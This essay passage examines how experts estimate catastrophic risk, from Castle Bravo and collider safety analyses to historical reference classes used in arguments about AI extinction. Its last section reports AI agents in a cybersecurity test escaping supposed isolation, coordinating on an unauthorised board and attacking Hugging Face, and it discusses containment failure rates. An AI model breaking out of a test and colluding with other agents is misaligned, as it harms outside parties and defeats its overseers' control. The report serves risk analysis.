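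Experts also make mistakes that do not cause human extinction. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted an explosion equivalent to 4–8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that the designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

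Eight years before Castle Bravo, Teller and his colleagues had circulated their report on burning the atmosphere, also at Los Alamos. They called it disquieting that energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of only about 1.6 at extreme temperatures. The Castle Bravo prediction was wrong by a factor of between 1.9 and 3.8. These factors are not directly comparable, because the 1946 report used deliberately pessimistic assumptions while the bomb's designers gave their best estimate. Still, the test showed that skilled physicists could leave an important reaction out of a model even with lives at stake.

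Ord and colleagues use such errors to question very small risk estimates. If a report calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, that figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the risk is about 1,000 times what the report calculated.

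One in 1,000 is probably not too high an estimate of the chance that a safety analysis is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. Neither figure comes from risk reports, which may be checked by more people. But the safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine that began running in 2000, had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The analysis put the yearly risk of disaster at less than two in a billion.

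Ord and colleagues also say that the American analysis was flawed because it ignored the anthropic shadow, an error that Tegmark and Bostrom corrected five years later. If Thomas is right, this was not an error, and Ord and colleagues lose their best example from collider physics. Their formula does not depend on that example, though, and they can still cite Castle Bravo.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned in a talk in Oxford probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. If there were a one-in-10,000 chance that the argument was flawed and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the risk from a flawed argument would be 10⁻¹⁰. That is 10³⁰ times his figure, so nearly all the risk would come from the possibility of a mistake.

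The weak point in this reasoning is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall, and most wild fears would be unfounded even if nobody had properly refuted them. Ord and colleagues call this probability the hardest part to estimate. They calculate that it must be below 0.15% for the LHC if the world would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000. They think it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without an argument. A physicist could reasonably reply that it is natural to start far below 0.15% for a process that nobody has ever seen destroy anything.

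Past errors can help to estimate how often arguments are flawed, but they are little help in estimating how often a flaw would mean extinction. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the chance that a single mistake matters. Giddings and Mangano did this by giving three arguments. They argued that black holes should evaporate, that any that did not should keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays without being destroyed, and that neutral, stable ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed white dwarfs. All three would have to be wrong for the collider to be dangerous. Ord and colleagues also suggest having a second team look for ways the disaster could happen, and checking a model's predictions for smaller, more common accidents. That check is possible for reactors or bombs, but a black hole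 destroying the Earth has no smaller, more common version to count.

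## How have these lists been used in arguments about AI?

People arguing about whether AI could wipe out humanity have no direct precedent to consult, so both sides use the history of other technologies. Those who think the danger is exaggerated cite false alarms, and those who fear it cite failed assurances and experts who were too quick to call something impossible.

### Old fears as a reason for calm

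In a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "every new technology that matters", from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He cited the Pessimists Archive as evidence. He acknowledged that a panic may start from a legitimate concern and then inflate it into hysteria (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

If Andreessen is right that every important technology causes a panic, then panics are equally common among harmful and harmless technologies, and a panic about AI is not evidence that AI is harmful or that it is safe. To conclude that AI is probably safe, Andreessen would also need to show that most of the technologies people panicked about turned out to be harmless.

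The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who then worked for Meta and has since founded AMI Labs, made a similar argument at a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. He mentioned Socrates's worry that writing would weaken memory, the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press, and a fear that train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. He has since used the printing press example again. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told a Paris technology fair that anyone who blocks AI models because they seem dangerous is being a "medieval obscurantist". He added that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those too.

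The printing press is an odd choice for a list of false alarms, because the Church feared losing control of doctrine and then did lose it. LeCun accepts that the alarm was correct. In an interview transcript on CEO Interviews, he says that printing led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe but still did more good than harm, and he contrasts Europe with the Ottoman Empire, which banned printing in Arabic for 200 years. Weighing the benefits against the harm is sensible, but this comparison can't show how much harm the ban did, because the two regions differed in many other ways.

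A common objection on AI safety forums is that lists of foolish fears about technology contain only technologies that turned out to be safe. Airships are missing, for instance, because the people who called them too dangerous for mass transport were right, and airlines stopped using them. The lists also tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments restricted for good reason. An opponent could list airships and a few harmful pesticides and conclude, with about as much justification, that AI will be unsafe.

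Some forum members defend a weaker version of the optimists' argument. They treat "new technology is usually good" as a default, much as most people treat "lying is wrong", and set it aside in a particular case when there is enough evidence against it. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is small. Someone can believe that AI will probably be among the best inventions ever and also that it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

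### Old errors as a reason for doubt

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used a different historical example. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he recalled that Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that the kind of AI people feared was centuries away. Russell wrote that the gap between an expert's denial and the discovery that refutes it may be a matter of hours. He added that none of this proves that AI will end the world.

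Russell's Rutherford example is weaker than it sounds, because Rutherford's remark was about proton beams. Also, only the idea of a chain reaction came within hours, and the first working reactor came nine years later. Still, nine years is much less than centuries, and Russell needed only to show that an expert's confidence is a poor reason to rule something out. The example is about whether a technology will arrive, so it isn't evidence about whether the technology will do harm.

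Five years later, Russell turned to disasters in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would, in Russell's summary, eliminate all serious risks from AI. Russell replied that this culture had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. Pinker could answer that he didn't mean societies like the Soviet Union, but he could hardly say that of Japan. The meltdowns refute the claim that a safety culture removes every serious risk, but they do not show how often such a culture fails.

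Russell also mocked the argument, which he had heard from other AI researchers, that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore, by induction, never will. The argument is weak because the machines people fear do not exist yet. Harmless calculators do not show how a machine that can outwit its owners would behave, so the record may contain no relevant cases.

LeCun called the risk of extinction "negligible" at the Toronto debate, according to *Munk debate on AI*, an online commentary. Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* responded with a list of failed assurances, arguing that plenty of experts had been certain their inventions were safe until people died. That is true, but a list made only of disasters leaves out the assurances that proved correct.

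### The same weakness on both sides

The blogger Scott Alexander compared the two uses of history in a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to a social media thread that argued, in effect, that people had been wrong to fear coffee, so they were wrong to fear AI. He considered several ways to make sense of this argument and found none convincing. Then he noticed that he had once liked Russell's story about Rutherford, which supports an argument with the same structure, that experts were wrong to call one thing impossible and so may be wrong to call superintelligent AI impossible.

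Alexander first treats each example as a proof that something can happen. Such a proof refutes only people who are completely certain it can't, and he thinks few are. It doesn't show that the thing is likely, just as one person winning the lottery doesn't give others a reason to expect to win.

Alexander then considers whether an example might remind people of many similar cases. Mentioning coffee might bring to mind the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and so suggest that fears are usually groundless. But people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, an addictive painkiller. The reminder is useful only if groundless fears are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander says that nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible in principle to do so. He adds that requiring such proof would eliminate more than 90% of public argument.

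He is right about technology in general. Narrower fields have better records than he suggests, such as the counts of drugs and weed-eating insects, but nobody has a register of AI systems that people feared and then built.

Alexander finally suggests that an example might be a small piece of evidence, like a remark that one side in a war has good tanks. If the speaker was looking for evidence that favoured that side, he says, the remark should barely change the listener's view, because any army is good at something. The same reasoning applies to the rival plumber who could question all 200 customers.

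Both arguments have this weakness, but they need different amounts of evidence. Russell concluded only that people should not rule out superintelligent AI, and a few good examples can support that. The coffee argument concludes that fears about AI are probably wrong, which is a claim about how often fears are wrong. Alexander's complaint would apply equally to Russell if Russell had used Rutherford to argue that superintelligence was likely.

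### Repair, and warnings that were partly right

Optimists have a better argument than a list of silly fears, which is that most technologies are dangerous in many possible versions, and people keep trying until they find one that works. Early engines, for example, often caught fire, and engineers made them safer by finding out what went wrong and adding firewalls and extinguishers. LeCun took this position at the Toronto debate too, where he expected AI to improve gradually and said that making it safe should be a process of experiment.

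In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people take decades to adopt powerful technologies, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that tests miss. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help identify patients whom the doctor has missed.

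They argue that governments can respond when a failure does happen. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new limits such as circuit breakers, which halt trading.

This argument explains why most technologies ended up safe enough, so it gives a reason to expect the same of AI. But it applies only if people notice a failure, survive it and have time to correct it before the next one. The optimists' cases all meet these conditions, while the AI disasters that worry Russell would not. The dispute is about whether AI systems will fail in small, visible ways first, and a list of old technologies can't settle that.

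Pessimists can also improve their argument. The blogger algon33 points out that many warnings people now laugh at came partly true. Machines put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses helped revolutionaries organise. Alexander makes the same point about coffee in a footnote. By algon33's account, the people who gave the warnings were wrong about the scale of the harm and missed the benefits, which outweighed it.

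The blogger accepts some of these warnings as correct too easily. One is the warning that television would destroy people's ability to read. The blogger gives no evidence that it did, and vague warnings tend to look right in hindsight. The better examples still affect the count of false alarms. If the loom and the coffee house move from "false" to "partly correct", the optimists' list gets shorter. The optimists still have evidence that societies often adopt a technology despite real harm and are glad they did, but that is little comfort if the harm is extinction.

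### Is there a reference class for AI?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class, though they call this "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a perfect one. They reject three candidates that others have proposed: the extinction of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They say none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer insights, but do not think they can supply a probability.

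They support this by showing how much forecasters disagree. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates have not converged since. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures for the chance of catastrophe from 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has given a figure of 10–20%, told CNN that people who give such figures are "really just making a wild guess".

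Others have tried to build reference classes anyway. Freitas-Groff collected several in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 document that he calls rough and non-academic, and calculated what each implies about extinction caused by AI more capable than people. His main results for a 50-year period are as follows.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
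| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | Chance of extinction, given none so far | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

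Much of the spread comes from how Freitas-Groff chose the cases. For the species class, he began with the arrival of humans, after which about half of the species of very large animals died out. People who worry about AI often cite this case, but they think of it because of the extinctions. To correct for this, he added apes that, as far as he knew, had never caused an extinction. Counting eight species of great ape lowers the average from 50% to about 6%, and counting all 450 or so species of primate lowers it to 0.1%. Nobody knows whether species such as lemurs should be included.

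For the inventions, he went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could "construct a story" about how they might cause something like extinction. None did. He started from a standard assumption that statisticians use when they know almost nothing about a rate, which amounts to having already seen one invention and half an extinction. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate is

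0.5 / (n + 1)

His figures imply that he counted either about 91 separate inventions, which gives a ten-year estimate of 0.5%, or about 10 broad categories of invention, which gives 4.5%. The two estimates differ only in how he counted the same history. The list also could not have included an extinction, because nobody would have been left to compile it, and the same applies to any record of assurances against extinction.

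Freitas-Groff expects the objection that each side will keep proposing reference classes that suit it, known as reference-class tennis. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely, for example, is relying heavily on the comparison with animals. This makes the disagreement easier to examine. The exercise is less useful as a source of probabilities, since his results, which he says are only a place to start, run from one in 10,000 to one in six, a range of more than 1,600-fold.

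### Lessons from disasters

People can also learn from disasters without calculating a rate. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from cases that include the space shuttle *Challenger*, Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX. They identify six patterns, such as constant rushing, a culture that discourages bad news, and the belief that safe parts make a safe system. They reject the idea of a risk "from AI" in general, and especially from hypothetical future inventions. In their view, harm comes from how machines, organisations and incentives interact.

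The Boeing case is about reference classes. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, which nobody explained to the pilots, and two fatal crashes followed. AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a model's good record in one setting as evidence that it is safe in another.

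Kroll and colleagues describe their cases as "salient examples of sociotechnical failures", so they chose them because they ended in failure. The patterns are worth looking for in AI companies, but the cases alone can't show that rushed companies have disasters more often than others. The paper does draw on research into organisations that stayed safe while doing dangerous work, which provides part of the comparison needed.

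The claim that the risks in such disasters were "well-known beforehand" needs care, since warnings look clearer in hindsight. It holds up best for *Challenger*, where engineers had repeatedly warned that a cold-weather launch could fail for the reason it did.

### Agents that got out of a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The case is an obvious candidate for the next list of failed assurances, though it may not meet the rules for entry.

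The rules require a dated statement, from before the event, that names a harm. METR wrote the phrase "supposedly isolated" afterwards. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* says that experts had not expected such a thing for decades, if ever, but that is also a later account of what people used to think, like Amano's remark about Fukushima. A test plan from before 11 July stating that the agents could not reach outside systems would qualify, even if it was private. Without such a statement, the incident shows that a barrier failed, but not that anybody had vouched for it.

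Whether an assurance failed would also depend on its wording. A promise that the agents had no internet access failed in July, but a promise that the test would not injure anyone may have held. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. The attack does not contradict that statement, which concerns a much larger harm.

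To turn one failure into a rate, someone compiling a list would have to count the tests in which the barrier held. The 700 agents should probably count as one failure because they were in the same test and in contact with each other. Similarly, three meltdowns caused by one tsunami should not count as independent failures.

Choosing which uneventful tests to include is harder. If a company ran 1,000 tests behind similar barriers and one failed, the failure rate is 0.1%. But if only 20 of those tests used agents able to find a flaw in the barrier, the relevant rate is one in 20, or 5%, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. A capable agent looking for a way out searches for flaws rather than coming across them by accident, so tests with weaker agents provide little evidence about whether the barrier will hold against it.

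Some of the tests that seemed uneventful may not have been. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a company can take that long to recognise an escape that another company has already reported, it may miss one that nobody reports. Earlier tests therefore belong under "unknown" unless somebody checked what the agents did.

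The incident also bears on the argument about repair, because people noticed the failure within days and could study it, as optimists would expect. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, which caution and regulation slow down. These agents did their damage during a test, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to use them.
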